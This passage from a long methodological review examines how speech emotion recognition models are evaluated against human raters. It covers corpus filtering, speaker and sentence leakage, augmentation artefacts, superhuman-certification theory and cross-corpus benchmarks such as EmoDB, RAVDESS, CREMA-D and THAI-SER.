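Filtering has legitimate uses. Burkhardt and colleagues made EmoDB to study how the voice changes with emotion, and they transcribed the clips that passed in fine phonetic detail, marking voice quality and articulation. A sentence that listeners don't hear as sad is a poor example of how sadness sounds. A psychologist who wants to know how people react to an angry voice likewise needs clips that participants will hear as angry. Some removed clips are probably badly acted. In EmoDB, the share of raters who agreed with a clip's label correlates at 0.82 with how natural raters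 found the clip.

The filter selects clips that suit the original purpose, but a test of how well a model recognises emotion needs clips that represent the speech the model will be used on. Accuracy on EmoDB's released clips therefore measures only how well a model recognises acted emotion that nearly all listeners can hear.

The other argument concerns training. THAI-SER's makers say that clips with low agreement could confuse a model, and they removed them for that reason. The evidence mostly goes against this. EmoDB's model improved on clear and ambiguous clips alike, though it also had more data. Chou and colleagues controlled for the amount by cutting each training set from MSP-Podcast to 32,831 clips:

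| Training clips | Macro-F1 on test clips with a majority | Macro-F1 on all test clips, all-inclusive scoring |
|---|---|---|
| With a majority | 0.237 | 0.366 |
| With a plurality | 0.214 | 0.380 |
| Any | 0.227 | 0.387 |

Training on ambiguous clips raised scores on the complete test set but slightly lowered them on the clearest clips. Training on all clips gave the best score on clips with a majority label in only seven of the 18 experiments. So a researcher who cares only about clear speech may have a reason to filter the training data. This does not harm the evaluation as long as the test set stays complete, because the score will then reflect any damage that a filtered test set would hide.

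### What to report

A study that uses a filtered corpus should report the filtering rule, the number of raters per clip, and whether the filter was applied to the training data, the test data or both. If the threshold was chosen to reach a target alpha, as in THAI-SER, the study should report the alpha from before filtering.

It also needs a table of clips kept and dropped for each emotion. A filter that removes few angry clips and many sad ones changes the chance level for accuracy and means that recall for sadness is measured on the easiest examples, and totals would not show this. The table should have separate columns for utterances with no leading emotion and those whose emotion the study chose to leave out. With these counts, a reader can apply the limits given above to each emotion's recall and average the results to get limits for UAR.

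A paper should report model and human scores for both the kept clips and the full set, comparing them on the same clips each time. For the better EmoDB model, this means reporting a UAR of 0.95 on the 231 clear clips and 0.90 on all 332, from four speakers. If the removed clips no longer exist, the paper should instead give the limits on the full-set score, which may be very wide.

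## Checking a score that is higher than the human rate

On CREMA-D, speech models now beat human listeners by a wide margin. In *AudioFM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a Google model that learned from 1.68 million unlabelled YouTube clips. They trained a linear classifier on the model's output, using 5,965 labelled CREMA-D clips by 73 actors, and tested it on 18 other actors. The classifier's macro-F1 was 68.7%, while CREMA-D's raters named the intended emotion in 40.9% of their answers. The two measures differ, but not by nearly enough to explain the 28-point gap.

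On RAVDESS, where the raters reached 62%, the models' lead is smaller and less certain. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) rebuilt models from five published papers. The best, a small classifier on top of wav2vec 2.0, got 70.8% right on unseen actors. *What Does it Take to Generalize SER Model Across Datasets?* (Ibrahim, Shehata and colleagues, 2024) adapted OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper. *Multimodal emotion recognition using hybrid deep feature fusion under speaker-independent evaluation* (Ibrahim, Ghoraba and Ghoraba, 2026) gave averaged acoustic measures to conventional classifiers.

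| Corpus | Raters, voice only | Model | Score on unseen actors | Actors tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 40.9% | AudioFM | 68.7% (macro-F1) | 18 |
| CREMA-D | 40.9% | Whisper | 80% | 1 |
| CREMA-D | 40.9% | Averaged acoustic measures | 47.1% | All 91, in five groups |
| RAVDESS | 62% | wav2vec 2.0 | 70.8% | All 24, in six groups |
| RAVDESS | 62% | Whisper | 74.7% | 1 |
| RAVDESS | 62% | AudioFM | 58.9% (macro-F1) | 4 |
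| RAVDESS | 62% | Averaged acoustic measures | 39.7% | All 24, one at a time |

Scores from only a few actors are imprecise. One RAVDESS actor has 60 spoken clips, so Whisper's 74.7% has a margin of error of about 11 points even if that actor is typical. The wav2vec 2.0 scores for the six groups of four actors had a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so AudioFM's 58.9% on one such group doesn't show that it is worse than the raters.

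The raters' 62% also counts calm and neutral as interchangeable. Baah-Mensah and Owusu describe their RAVDESS tests as having eight emotions, but one of their tables lists seven for the wav2vec 2.0 result. If they merged calm and neutral, the model had much the same allowance as the raters. Otherwise, its lead is larger than the difference between the two scores.

A lead like this can come from a flaw in the test or from a real advantage. The flaws are easier to check.

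### The same input and the same labels

Some of the highest published scores belong to models that also use video of the actor's face. *Multimodal Self-Attention Network with Temporal Alignment for Audio-Visual Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports 89.5% on CREMA-D and 89.3% on RAVDESS, both on actors not in the training data. These scores are 49 and 27 points above the human rates for voice alone. Raters who had both face and voice reached 63.6% and 80%, so the scores are 26 and 9 points above theirs.

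The labels also need checking. According to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, many earlier studies of speech models took their CREMA-D labels from raters who also saw the face, or didn't say which labels they used. The 40.9% human rate is how often people identify the intended emotion from the voice alone, so it is the wrong comparison for any of those scores.

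### Actors the model has already heard

A *random split* shuffles all the clips and sets some aside for testing, so the same actors appear in training and test. A *speaker-independent split* puts all of an actor's clips in either training or test. Baah-Mensah and Owusu trained every model with both splits, as did Ibrahim, Ghoraba and Ghoraba. These are the accuracies for models that used only audio.

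| Model | Corpus | Random split | Unseen actors | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier | RAVDESS | 84.7% | 70.8% | 14.0 |
| Vision transformer on spectrograms | RAVDESS | 52.4% | 38.5% | 13.9 |
| Recurrent network with attention | RAVDESS | 74.2% | 52.1% | 22.0 |
| Averaged acoustic measures | RAVDESS | 70.8% | 39.7% | 31.1 |
| EmoFormer, a convolutional network with a transformer | RAVDESS | 91.5% | 55.2% | 36.3 |
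| Convolutional network | RAVDESS | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 |
| Averaged acoustic measures | CREMA-D | 54.1% | 47.1% | 7.0 |

Five of the six models score higher than RAVDESS's raters on a random split, but only wav2vec 2.0 does on unseen actors. A small drop between the two tests can mean that the model learned little, as with the vision transformer.

The drop on CREMA-D is much smaller, perhaps because its 91 actors give a model enough voices to learn from. SAVEE has only four speakers, so at most three are available for training. On that dataset, even wav2vec 2.0 lost 26 points, and the convolutional network lost 63. Some of these losses therefore come from training on too few voices rather than from leakage.

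Baah-Mensah and Owusu's data don't support their conclusion that most of the published performance on acted corpora is speaker recognition, not emotion recognition. Every actor in these corpora plays every emotion, so knowing who is speaking doesn't reveal the emotion. A random split lets the model learn how each actor sounds when angry or sad. Familiarity with a speaker's voice helps people too. Ibrahim, Shehata and colleagues cite an experiment in which 12 listeners recognised 87.3% of emotions from speakers they knew and 64.7% from strangers. A random-split score is a fair measure for a system that will serve speakers it has trained on, but the comparable human score is that of listeners who know the actors.

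Speaker information can also enter through normalisation, the rescaling of acoustic measures before training. Baah-Mensah and Owusu note that Pepino, Riera and Ferrer, who designed the wav2vec 2.0 classifier in this comparison, reported two scores on unseen RAVDESS actors in 2021. The scores were 75.7% with ordinary normalisation and 84.3% when they rescaled each speaker's clips using that speaker's own averages. For a test speaker, this average covers a full set of acted emotions, so it gives the model information about the middle of that person's range. A rater judging a single clip doesn't have this information. A researcher can check for this by calculating the averages from the training speakers alone.

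In recorded conversations, holding out one speaker isn't enough to keep that speaker's voice out of the training data, because people talk over each other. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) reports that a clip of one speaker in IEMOCAP often contains some of the partner's speech, so it puts both partners on the same side of the split. It also reports that half of earlier IEMOCAP studies had split the recordings at random.

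### Repeated sentences and altered copies

Holding out speakers doesn't help if the words reveal the emotion. Atmaja and Sasou (2022) tested this in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, using a Japanese corpus in which 100 people each speak 200 sentences, 50 for each of four emotions. They trained the same network on 14,400 clips under four kinds of split.

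| Test clips | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 89.4% |
| New speakers | 86.6% |
| New sentences | 62.4% |
| New speakers and new sentences | 70.7% |

Human listeners scored 75.5% on this corpus. The network appears to beat them by 11 points when tested on new speakers, but it scores five points below them when the sentences are also new. Each sentence in the corpus is spoken with only one emotion, as are many in SAVEE, so a network can learn to identify the emotion from the sound of the words.

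New sentences alone were harder than new speakers and new sentences together, which is odd, but the test sets may explain it. Each test had 400 clips, and the counts suggest that the new-sentence test used only four sentences, each spoken by all 100 people, while the combined test used 40. If those four sentences were unusual, they would be enough to lower the score.

The words can't reveal the emotion in RAVDESS or CREMA-D, but a model may have learned what anger sounds like only in the two RAVDESS sentences. Training on one sentence and testing on the other would show how much this matters.

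*Augmentation* adds altered copies of clips, such as versions with noise or a different pitch, to give a model more training data. If researchers make the copies before splitting the data, versions of the same recording end up in both the training and test sets. With three altered copies of each clip and a random 80/20 split, the chance that a test clip has no other version in the training set is 0.2³, or under 1%.

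EmoFormer's result on a fourth corpus, EARS, seems to isolate this effect. Baah-Mensah and Owusu used 749 EARS clips, one for each of 107 speakers in each of seven emotions. With a random split, the model therefore couldn't have trained on another clip of the same speaker and emotion as a test clip, only on stretched or pitch-shifted copies of the test clip itself. Its accuracy was 80.4% with the random split and 49.6% on unseen speakers, and the copies are the probable main cause of the 31-point gap. Splitting the original recordings first and augmenting only the training part would keep these copies out of the training data.

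### Tuning on the test clips and differences between recording sessions

When researchers try many versions of a model and report the one that does best on the test clips, its score is partly luck. Suppose 20 versions would each get 60% right in the long run. On 240 clips, the size of AudioFM's RAVDESS test, chance gives each score a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the best of the 20 would average about 66% if their errors were independent. Versions of one model make similar mistakes, so the real gain is smaller, but it could still make a model that only matches the raters appear to beat them.

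Choosing between even two versions of a classifier can affect the reported score. Li and colleagues report that AudioFM scores 68.7% on CREMA-D with a plain linear classifier and 64.9% with an extra normalisation step. They rightly publish both, but anyone who quotes only the higher figure has used the test clips to choose between the classifiers.

The usual safeguard is to make all such choices on a third group of speakers, the validation set. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, distributes the CREMA-D audio divided into 5,144 training clips, 738 validation clips and 1,556 test clips, with each speaker in only one part. To check a suspicious score, one can choose the version again using the validation speakers, then run that version once on the test speakers.

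A recording can also reveal its label through something other than the voice. *Exploring Transfer Learning for Low Resource Emotional TTS* (2019) says that the makers of EmoV-DB, a corpus of five acted emotions, recorded each speaker's emotions in different sessions. If the microphone's position or the recording level changed between sessions, a model could learn to recognise the session. Ibrahim, Shehata and colleagues tested Whisper on 11 corpora using each corpus's full list of emotions, and it scored highest on EmoV-DB, with 80.9% on an unseen speaker. That doesn't prove the sessions helped, since the corpus includes sleepy and amused speech, which may be easy to recognise.

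A simple check is to cut the speech out of every clip and train the model on the silence that remains. Any score clearly above chance must then come from the recording conditions. Testing on held-out speakers doesn't rule this out, because the recording sessions may differ in the same way for every speaker.

### Near-perfect scores on TESS

TESS, which was recorded by two actresses, is an extreme example of a flawed comparison with the human rate. Its student raters recognised 82% of the emotions. *Speech Emotion Recognition Using MFCC Features and LSTM-Based Deep Learning Model* (Adelekun, Ademola and colleagues, 2026) reports 99% for a recurrent neural network, using a random split of the clips. *Transforming the Embeddings* (2023) lists published TESS scores that rise from 85% in 2019 to 100% in 2022, and *EMO-TTA* (2025) still used random splits.

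A random split makes the task very easy. Each of the two actresses says "Say the word" followed by one of 200 words, in each of seven emotions. That makes 14 combinations of voice and emotion, and for every test clip the training data has about 160 others with the same voice, emotion and opening words. The model only has to match the clip to one of these 14 combinations. Adelekun and colleagues also tried a support vector machine on 40 acoustic measures averaged over each clip. Averaging discards all changes over time, but the model still reached 98%.

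Holding out words doesn't make the test much harder. AudioFM scored 99.8% on 40 words it hadn't trained on, with both actresses in the training and test sets. When Ibrahim, Shehata and colleagues trained Whisper on one actress and tested it on the other, it chose the correct emotion out of seven 55.5% of the time. On the same corpus, a model can score 17 points above people or 26 points below them, depending on the split.

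The lower score isn't a good estimate of how well a model recognises emotion in new voices either. A model trained on one actress can't separate the features of anger in her voice from the features particular to her. Adding ten other corpora to the training data raised Whisper's accuracy on the unseen actress from 67.0% to 71.1% in a four-emotion test. TESS has only two speakers, too few to average over for a dependable figure.

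### Real advantages over the raters

AudioFM's lead on CREMA-D passes most of these checks. Li and colleagues put different actors in the training and test sets and used no augmentation when they trained the classifier. The same sentences appear in both sets, but in CREMA-D the sentence doesn't reveal the emotion. A flaw large enough to add 28 points seems unlikely, and the model could have a real advantage for three plausible reasons.

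The classifier learned from thousands of CREMA-D clips with the correct label attached, whereas the raters never found out whether they were right. To test whether this explains the classifier's higher score, one can give raters labelled examples first, or test the model on a corpus it wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues did the latter when they applied their CREMA-D classifier, without further training, to the 1,056 RAVDESS clips that show emotions found in both corpora. They compared the result only with other models. Comparing it with the RAVDESS raters' answers on the same clips would show whether the model can beat people without practice on the corpus.

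A model can score higher than people by being more consistent. A person may weigh pitch, loudness and speed differently from one clip to the next, while a model always combines them in the same way. The psychologist Paul Meehl found in 1954 that simple formulas could predict better than experts, and Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that a model trained to imitate experts' judgements could outperform those experts. Goldberg's method suits emotional speech. If a model trained only on raters' answers identifies the intended emotion more often than the raters do, it must have gained from consistency, because its training data did not include the actors' instructions.

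Pooling the raters' votes is a quicker test because it averages out their inconsistencies. On CREMA-D's voice-only clips, voting raised human accuracy by 0.7 points, so inconsistency explains almost none of the model's lead. Inconsistency could explain much of the lead in Emozionalmente, where voting added 12.7 points.

A model may score above the human rate because it has learned how these actors follow instructions. Listeners recognise CREMA-D's sad clips no more often than chance, but a model trained on the labels can learn that a quiet, flat delivery in this corpus often means the actor was asked to sound sad.

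Correcting the listeners' answers using the training actors can show whether they hear this difference but give it the wrong name. Suppose 60% of the training clips with seven votes for "neutral" and three for "sad" were acted as sad. The corrected panel then answers "sad" for every test clip with the same votes. If this brings the panel close to the model's score, the model's advantage comes mostly from having learned which emotions go with the differences listeners hear in this corpus. If a wide gap remains, the model is probably using differences in sound that the votes don't reflect. Either way, the advantage may disappear with actors who had a different director.

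### Certifying a model without knowing the right answers

Human answer keys contain mistakes even in exact subjects. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), a test of research calculations in physics, Chandra and colleagues found that several model answers first marked wrong were right and the human solutions were wrong. For many tasks, the key cannot be checked. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that even then, it is sometimes possible to show that a model is more accurate than the average annotator.

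The first step limits the annotators' accuracy. Let h be their average accuracy against the unknown right answers, and A the rate at which two of them agree. Two annotators always agree when both are right. The theorem assumes that an annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right on items that another annotator got right, so two annotators are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaged over pairs, this gives A ≥ h², or

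h ≤ √A

The second step sets a minimum for the model's accuracy, m. Let G be the rate at which the model matches the panel label. Where the panel is right, every match is a correct answer. Where the panel is wrong, every match is an error, but the theorem assumes that on these items the model gives the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. The correct answers that G misses therefore make up for the errors that it counts, and

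m ≥ G

If G is greater than √A, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

Xu and colleagues apply this to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people classified by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Five annotators judged each of the 10,000 test pairs and agreed about 77.3% of the time, so their average accuracy is at most √0.773, or 87.9%. A language model called SemBERT matched the panel label on 91.9% of the pairs, so its accuracy is at least that high. Allowing for sampling error, Xu and colleagues are 99.97% confident that the model is better. On a sentiment test with only 1,821 items, a lead of 3.2 points gave them just 62% confidence. RAVDESS has 1,440 spoken clips, so a small lead there would be similarly inconclusive.

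The theorem needs a right answer that exists apart from what people say, and perceived emotion has none. When 70% of listeners hear a clip as sad and 30% as neutral, nobody has made a mistake. Yet on a corpus of such clips, a model that always answers "sad" would count as superhuman under the theorem, because it matches the majority vote of a five-listener panel 83.7% of the time, while √A is 76%.

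When the label is the actor's instruction, there is a right answer, but the second assumption can fail badly. If a model copied the CREMA-D panel's voice-only choice on every clip, the theorem would imply an accuracy of at least 100%, but its real accuracy would be 41.6%. The assumption fails because the model is never right where the panel is wrong. Any model trained on panel labels will tend to repeat the panel's mistakes.

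Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some right answers to check the assumptions. Acted corpora already record which emotion the actor was told to portray in every clip, so researchers can measure the accuracy of the model and the raters directly, without the theorem.

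## Comparing scores from different corpora

Researchers often test one model on several corpora and interpret differences in its scores as differences in how well it handles a language or setting. Tawfik, Obeidat and colleagues (2026), in *FedEmoNet*, trained a model on German clips from EmoDB and English clips from RAVDESS. It correctly classified 99.1% of held-out clips from EmoDB and 99.0% from RAVDESS, but 68.2% from CREMA-D, which it had not trained on. *FedEmoNet* attributes such drops to changes in recording conditions, speakers and cultural patterns of expression.

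People also find CREMA-D much harder than EmoDB. Listeners name the intended emotion from the voice about 85% of the time for EmoDB and 40.9% for CREMA-D. The model's score is 31 points lower on CREMA-D and the human rate is 44 points lower, so the model's lead over people is larger on CREMA-D. The model's 68.2% may still include a loss from moving to an unfamiliar corpus, but we can't tell how large that loss is from the scores alone.

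The 99% figures are also doubtful. Tawfik and colleagues write that no speaker is in both the training and test data. But the RAVDESS test set has 288 clips and each actor has 60, so the test set can't contain every clip from each of its actors. If some actors are in both sets, the score is too high and the drop to CREMA-D looks larger than it is.

### Human rates for five sets of recordings

Livingstone and Russo compare the voice-only rate for RAVDESS with the rates for other collections, including GEMEP, the Geneva corpus with 17 emotions.

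| Recordings | Voice-only rate | Emotions | Listeners and their options | Clips they heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German sentences | 85% | 7 | 20 students | Either all of EmoDB's recordings or only the released ones |
| Portuguese sentences | 75% | Probably 7 | No details given | No details given |
| RAVDESS | 60% | 8 for speech, 6 for song | 247 students, who could also answer "None of these are correct" | The best two takes, chosen by face and voice |
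| GEMEP | 44% | 17 | Listeners from the actors' own region, who could also answer "neutral" | 154 portrayals |
| CREMA-D | 41% | 6 | 2,443 people online | Every clip the makers released |

The listening tests for RAVDESS, CREMA-D and GEMEP differ in every column of the table, although Livingstone and Russo call their RAVDESS scores comparable to those of the other two. The 60% for RAVDESS also combines speech and song. The score for speech alone is 62%, with calm and neutral counted as interchangeable.

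Human accuracy was similar on GEMEP and CREMA-D, but the tasks were very different. GEMEP's listeners chose from 18 labels, some as close as hot anger and irritation. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time on GEMEP and 17% on CREMA-D.

The 85% comes from files that Felix Burkhardt, one of EmoDB's makers, sent to Livingstone and Russo. *Emotion Recognition in Low-Resource Settings* (2019) gives 86% as the average in EmoDB's listening test. If these averages cover only the released clips, the makers had already excluded any clip with a recognition rate below 80%. If they cover all the recordings, the released clips must average about 88% or more, because the clips that failed the recognition rule lower the overall average.

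Livingstone and Russo also cite evidence that people recognise emotion better in members of their own cultural group. They chose Toronto students to rate Toronto actors, and warn that GEMEP's recognition rates might change with North American listeners.

### What makes one corpus harder than another

A longer list of emotions lowers scores, and some emotions lower them more than others. The same network, trained on THAI-SER's studio recordings, had a UAR of 57.8% with five emotions and 62.6% with four, when frustration was left out. Removing an emotion raises the chance level from 20% to 25%, but frustration is also unusually easy to confuse with other emotions. The directors had actors play it as less intense than anger, and raters often took it for anger, sadness or neutral speech. Anger and frustration can also share a raised pitch and energy, according to *Review and Comparative Analysis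 of Databases for Speech Emotion Recognition*.

Even experts disagree when a study covers many emotions. In *EMONET-VOICE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk et al., 2025), people with psychology degrees judged synthetic speech for 40 emotions, and the reliability of their ratings (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.14. That figure isn't comparable with a kappa from RAVDESS, because each rater judged how strongly one named emotion was present instead of choosing an emotion from a list.

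The mix of emotions can also vary between speakers within a corpus. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) found that EmoDB's original release has no disgusted clips from one speaker and only one fearful clip from another. A test on the second speaker therefore measures recall for fear on a single clip.

Intensity can produce a gap without any difference in the actors, the sentences or the listeners. With voice alone, RAVDESS's raters recognised 53% of the normal clips and 67% of the strong ones, leaving out neutral speech. Suppose someone builds two corpora from these clips, one with 20% strong clips and the other with 80%. The human rates would be

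0.8 × 53% + 0.2 × 67% = 55.8%

0.2 × 53% + 0.8 × 67% = 64.2%

The 8.4-point gap is the difference between the shares of strong clips (0.6) times the difference between the two rates (14 points). In THAI-SER's scripted recordings, the panel's accuracy was 50.1% at low intensity and 69.1% at high intensity, so the same two mixtures would differ by 11.4 points. A researcher can remove this effect by scoring each intensity separately and averaging the scores with the same weights for both corpora, but only if both corpora record intensity. CREMA-D's actors spoke one sentence at three intensity levels and the other eleven at no specified level.

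Actors differ in skill, and corpus makers choose them in different ways. RAVDESS uses the best 24 of the 58 professional actors who auditioned. Livingstone and Russo cite one study in which listeners recognised emotions more readily from actors than from lay speakers, and a more recent one in which actors had only a marginal advantage. In THAI-SER, the panel was right on 60.6% of clips by actors over 25 and 56.7% of clips by younger actors, though the same directors guided both groups.

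Repeated sentences may help a model more than they help people. THAI-SER's scripted part has only three sentences, which every actor says in every emotion, while the improvised part has free dialogue. The network's accuracy on four emotions was 74.0% with only scripted speech and 61.8% with only improvised speech. On the clips that passed the agreement filter, the panel's accuracy was 79.8% for scripted speech and 75.3% for improvised speech. The gap was 4.5 points for people and about 12 for the model, although the panel also had to consider frustration.

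Recording conditions also affect scores. The five-emotion network, trained on studio speech, was 59.8% accurate on studio speech and 46.6% accurate on sessions recorded over Zoom. Even clean recordings can differ after processing. THAI-SER's makers adjusted every clip to the same average loudness, so a shout is no louder on average than a murmur. For RAVDESS, Livingstone and Russo scaled each actor's whole recording by a single amount to keep the differences in loudness between emotions. A model can therefore use loudness to recognise anger in RAVDESS but mostly can't in THAI-SER.

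Acted and unacted corpora often differ in the source of their labels as well as the type of speech. *VoxEmo* lists the label source for 35 corpora. Of the 28 acted corpora, 24 label only the intended emotion, two label only the perceived emotion and two label both. All seven unacted corpora label only the perceived emotion. A model's lower score on unacted speech may therefore be due to difficulty with natural expression, the change from actors' instructions to raters' votes as the source of the labels, or both.

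Filtering adds to all of this. EmoDB's 535 original clips are easier than its full set of 816, and CREMA-D has no comparable filter.

### Ways to put scores on the same footing

One remedy is to keep only the emotions that the corpora share. *Leveraging Cross-Attention Transformer and Multi-Feature Fusion for Cross-Linguistic Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) uses happiness, sadness, anger and neutral speech from seven corpora in five languages. This equalises the chance level, but the same label can cover different kinds of speech in different corpora. In IEMOCAP, for example, researchers usually count excited speech as happy.

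The human rate is harder to adjust because the raters chose from the full list of emotions. RAVDESS shares six emotions with CREMA-D, and on those clips its raters were right about 59% of the time. Some of their wrong answers were "surprised" or "calm", which they couldn't have chosen in a six-way test. A few of those answers would have been correct with only six options, so 59% is probably too low for anger, fear and the other emotions that have no lenient scoring rule. Measuring the six-way rate would require a new listening test.

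Leaving out neutral clips also lowers the score considerably. In CREMA-D, the voice-only panel's label matches the intended emotion on 41.6% of all clips but only 33% of clips of the five non-neutral emotions, because raters recognised neutral speech so well.

Another remedy is chance correction, which works as it does in kappa. If s is the score and K the number of emotions, the corrected score is

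(s − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

After correcting for chance, CREMA-D's human rate of 40.9% becomes (0.409 − 0.167) / 0.833 = 0.29, and GEMEP's 44%, with 18 labels, becomes 0.41. GEMEP's listeners now lead CREMA-D's by 0.12 instead of three percentage points. The same correction changes the THAI-SER network's scores of 57.8% and 62.6% to 0.47 and 0.50.

The formula assumes that someone who doesn't know the answer guesses among all the labels, but listeners usually hesitate between two or three. Suppose listeners can always tell an excited voice from a subdued one but can't tell apart the emotions within either group. With two excited and two subdued emotions, they score 50%, or 0.33 after correction. With three of each, they score 33%, or 0.20 after correction. The corrected scores differ even though the listeners hear equally well in both tests.

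The remaining methods can change which corpus looks hardest. The table applies several measures to the scores of the support vector machine that Keesing and colleagues tested. The scores are old, but the calculations are the same for a current model.

| | EmoDB | RAVDESS | CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's UAR | 82.1% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| Human rate | 84.3% | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| Model's UAR, corrected for chance | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
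| Model's UAR divided by the human rate | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.63 |
| Model's rank among seven systems | 1st | 1st | 3rd |

Dividing the model's score by the human rate takes account of unclear acting, which makes a corpus hard for people and often for models. By this ratio, the model does equally well on EmoDB and RAVDESS, which seems fairer than a gap of 21 points. But the ratio makes the model look best on CREMA-D, where raters do worst. Anything that lowers the human rate raises the ratio, including careless raters, a confusing list of options, and actors whose habits a trained model can learn but a first-time listener can't. Correcting both scores for chance before dividing raises the ratio for CREMA-D to 2.07 and hardly changes the other two.

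The human rate also has to measure the same thing in each corpus. For IEMOCAP, it measures agreement with a panel, so a ratio based on it isn't comparable with one for EmoDB.

Applying the same filter to both corpora removes one unfair advantage. A researcher could keep only the CREMA-D clips whose intended emotion at least 80% of raters recognised, as EmoDB's makers did with their own clips. But the same threshold has a different effect if the number of raters differs. A clip that 75% of all listeners would recognise passes 41% of the time with 20 raters, 53% with ten and 63% with five. The filter would also remove most of CREMA-D's sad clips and few of its neutral ones, so the emotions would no longer be balanced. Where the ratings exist, it is better to compare the corpora without the filter.

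Ranking models within each corpus avoids comparing the corpora, since every model is tested on the same clips and labels. In Keesing and colleagues' table, the support vector machine has the highest score on 7 of 15 corpora and a convolutional network on 6 others. These ranks are useful for choosing between the two, but they can't be used to tell whether the support vector machine does worse on German than on English. They also leave out the size of a lead, which on RAVDESS is 0.6 points between first and second place. And a ranking is only fair if all the models were prepared the same way. Keesing and colleagues tuned the support vector machine's settings by cross-validation but didn't tune the neural networks.

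### Training on one corpus and testing on another

A cross-corpus test trains a model on one corpus and scores it on another, so the model can't benefit from having trained on the same actors, the same room or the same makers' choice of clips. Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, using eight pretrained speech models and five corpora: CREMA-D, RAVDESS, EmoDB, MESD (Mexican Spanish) and AESDD (Greek). They kept each pretrained model fixed, trained a small classifier on its output, and used the five emotions that all the corpora share, leaving out neutral. In each of five rounds, they trained on four fifths of one corpus and tested on a fifth of another.

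TRILLsson, a model designed to capture the sound of speech rather than its words, performed best of the eight. The table gives its accuracy with a small convolutional classifier.

| Trained on | Tested on CREMA-D | RAVDESS | EmoDB | MESD | AESDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 79.7% | 72.4% | 79.3% | 51.7% | 67.9% |
| RAVDESS | 62.2% | 96.4% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 58.8% |
| EmoDB | 54.8% | 72.4% | 98.7% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
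| MESD | 49.7% | 48.7% | 58.0% | 88.9% | 63.0% |
| AESDD | 53.2% | 69.5% | 91.1% | 53.3% | 93.4% |

The classifier trained on American speech from CREMA-D does as well on German as on other clips from CREMA-D. The one trained on Greek gets 91.1% on EmoDB, which is in German, and 53.2% on CREMA-D. Those two scores alone don't show that it works on German but fails on English, because every classifier trained on another corpus scores between 50% and 62% on CREMA-D, including the one trained on English from RAVDESS.

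The four classifiers trained on other corpora average 77% accuracy on EmoDB, 66% on RAVDESS and 55% on CREMA-D. Human accuracy is also highest on EmoDB and lowest on CREMA-D. One would expect this pattern if much of the difference came from how clearly the clips express the emotion, but three corpora are too few to prove anything.

The scores for training and testing on the same corpus are less reliable. Phukan and colleagues don't say whether their five-fold split keeps training and test speakers separate, and 96.4% is far above what other models have reached on unseen RAVDESS actors. The drop from 96.4% to 72.4% for a classifier trained on another corpus therefore probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by changing corpora.

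The THAI-SER paper reports a similar test with IEMOCAP. It trains a small network from scratch on each of the two corpora and tests it on the other, on EmoDB and on EMOVO, an Italian corpus by six actors. Because IEMOCAP and THAI-SER differ in size, it repeats the experiment with sessions matched for gender, emotions and type of speech, and with both corpora cut to the same number of hours. These are the UAR scores.

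| Trained on | The other of the two corpora | EmoDB | EMOVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAI-SER | 37.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% |
| IEMOCAP | 37.5% | 36.6% | 33.8% |
| THAI-SER, cut to match | 34.7% | 50.4% | 42.4% |
| IEMOCAP, cut to match | 38.6% | 35.8% | 33.6% |

If the tests used the four basic emotions, as seems likely, chance is 25% and none of these scores is good. Still, the network trained on Thai scores about 15 points higher on German than the one trained on English, and matching the amount of data barely changes that gap. English is much closer to German than Thai is, so similarity between languages can't explain the gap.

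THAI-SER's filter may be the reason, since the network learned only from clips that raters found clear, and EmoDB consists of such clips. The use of fixed sentences in both corpora is a less likely cause. When THAI-SER's makers trained on only the scripted part of the full corpus, UAR on EmoDB was 46.2%, compared with 49.8% for the improvised part.

### Benchmarks with many corpora

EmoBox, a benchmark of 32 corpora in 14 languages, makes results reproducible by fixing the training and test sets. *CAMEO* (2025), which presents another multilingual collection, argues that EmoBox makes the data easier to get but doesn't resolve the differences between the corpora.

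The corpora also differ in how their clips are split into training and test sets. *VoxEmo* follows EmoBox's rules, which depend on the number of speakers. Corpora with more than six speakers go into four folds, with no speaker in both training and test sets, and those with four to six speakers hold out one speaker at a time. Corpora with fewer than four speakers, or with emotions spread very unevenly over speakers, have their clips split at random. TESS has two speakers, so its score measures how well a model recognizes emotion in voices it heard in training, whereas RAVDESS's score measures this for new voices. An average over all the corpora mixes these two kinds of score.

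*VoxEmo* tests two open-weight audio language models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, which take a recording and a written instruction and reply in text. It tests them on 35 corpora in 15 languages, without training them on the corpora first. Both have about seven billion parameters and are far behind the strongest current systems. Even with the best of five prompts for each corpus, they scored below EmoBox's trained classifiers on all 30 corpora where a comparison was possible. On eight corpora, neither model's best macro-F1 reached 20%.

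The prompt alone could change a corpus's rank. For Qwen2-Audio, the best and worst prompts were more than 20 points apart on 11 corpora and 49 points apart on TESS. Asking the model to transcribe the speech before answering lowered its macro-F1 by as much as 46.7 points on CREMA-D, where the words carry no information about the emotion, but helped on six of the seven unacted corpora. Adding this request could therefore reverse a gap between CREMA-D and a corpus of podcasts.

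Audio Flamingo 3 was also trained on some of the corpora. Its published training data include IEMOCAP and MELD, a corpus of television clips. Qwen2-Audio's training data are undisclosed, so nobody can check whether they include any of the corpora. If a model scores well on a corpus it was trained on and poorly on one it wasn't, the difference is no evidence that it handles one language or setting better than another.

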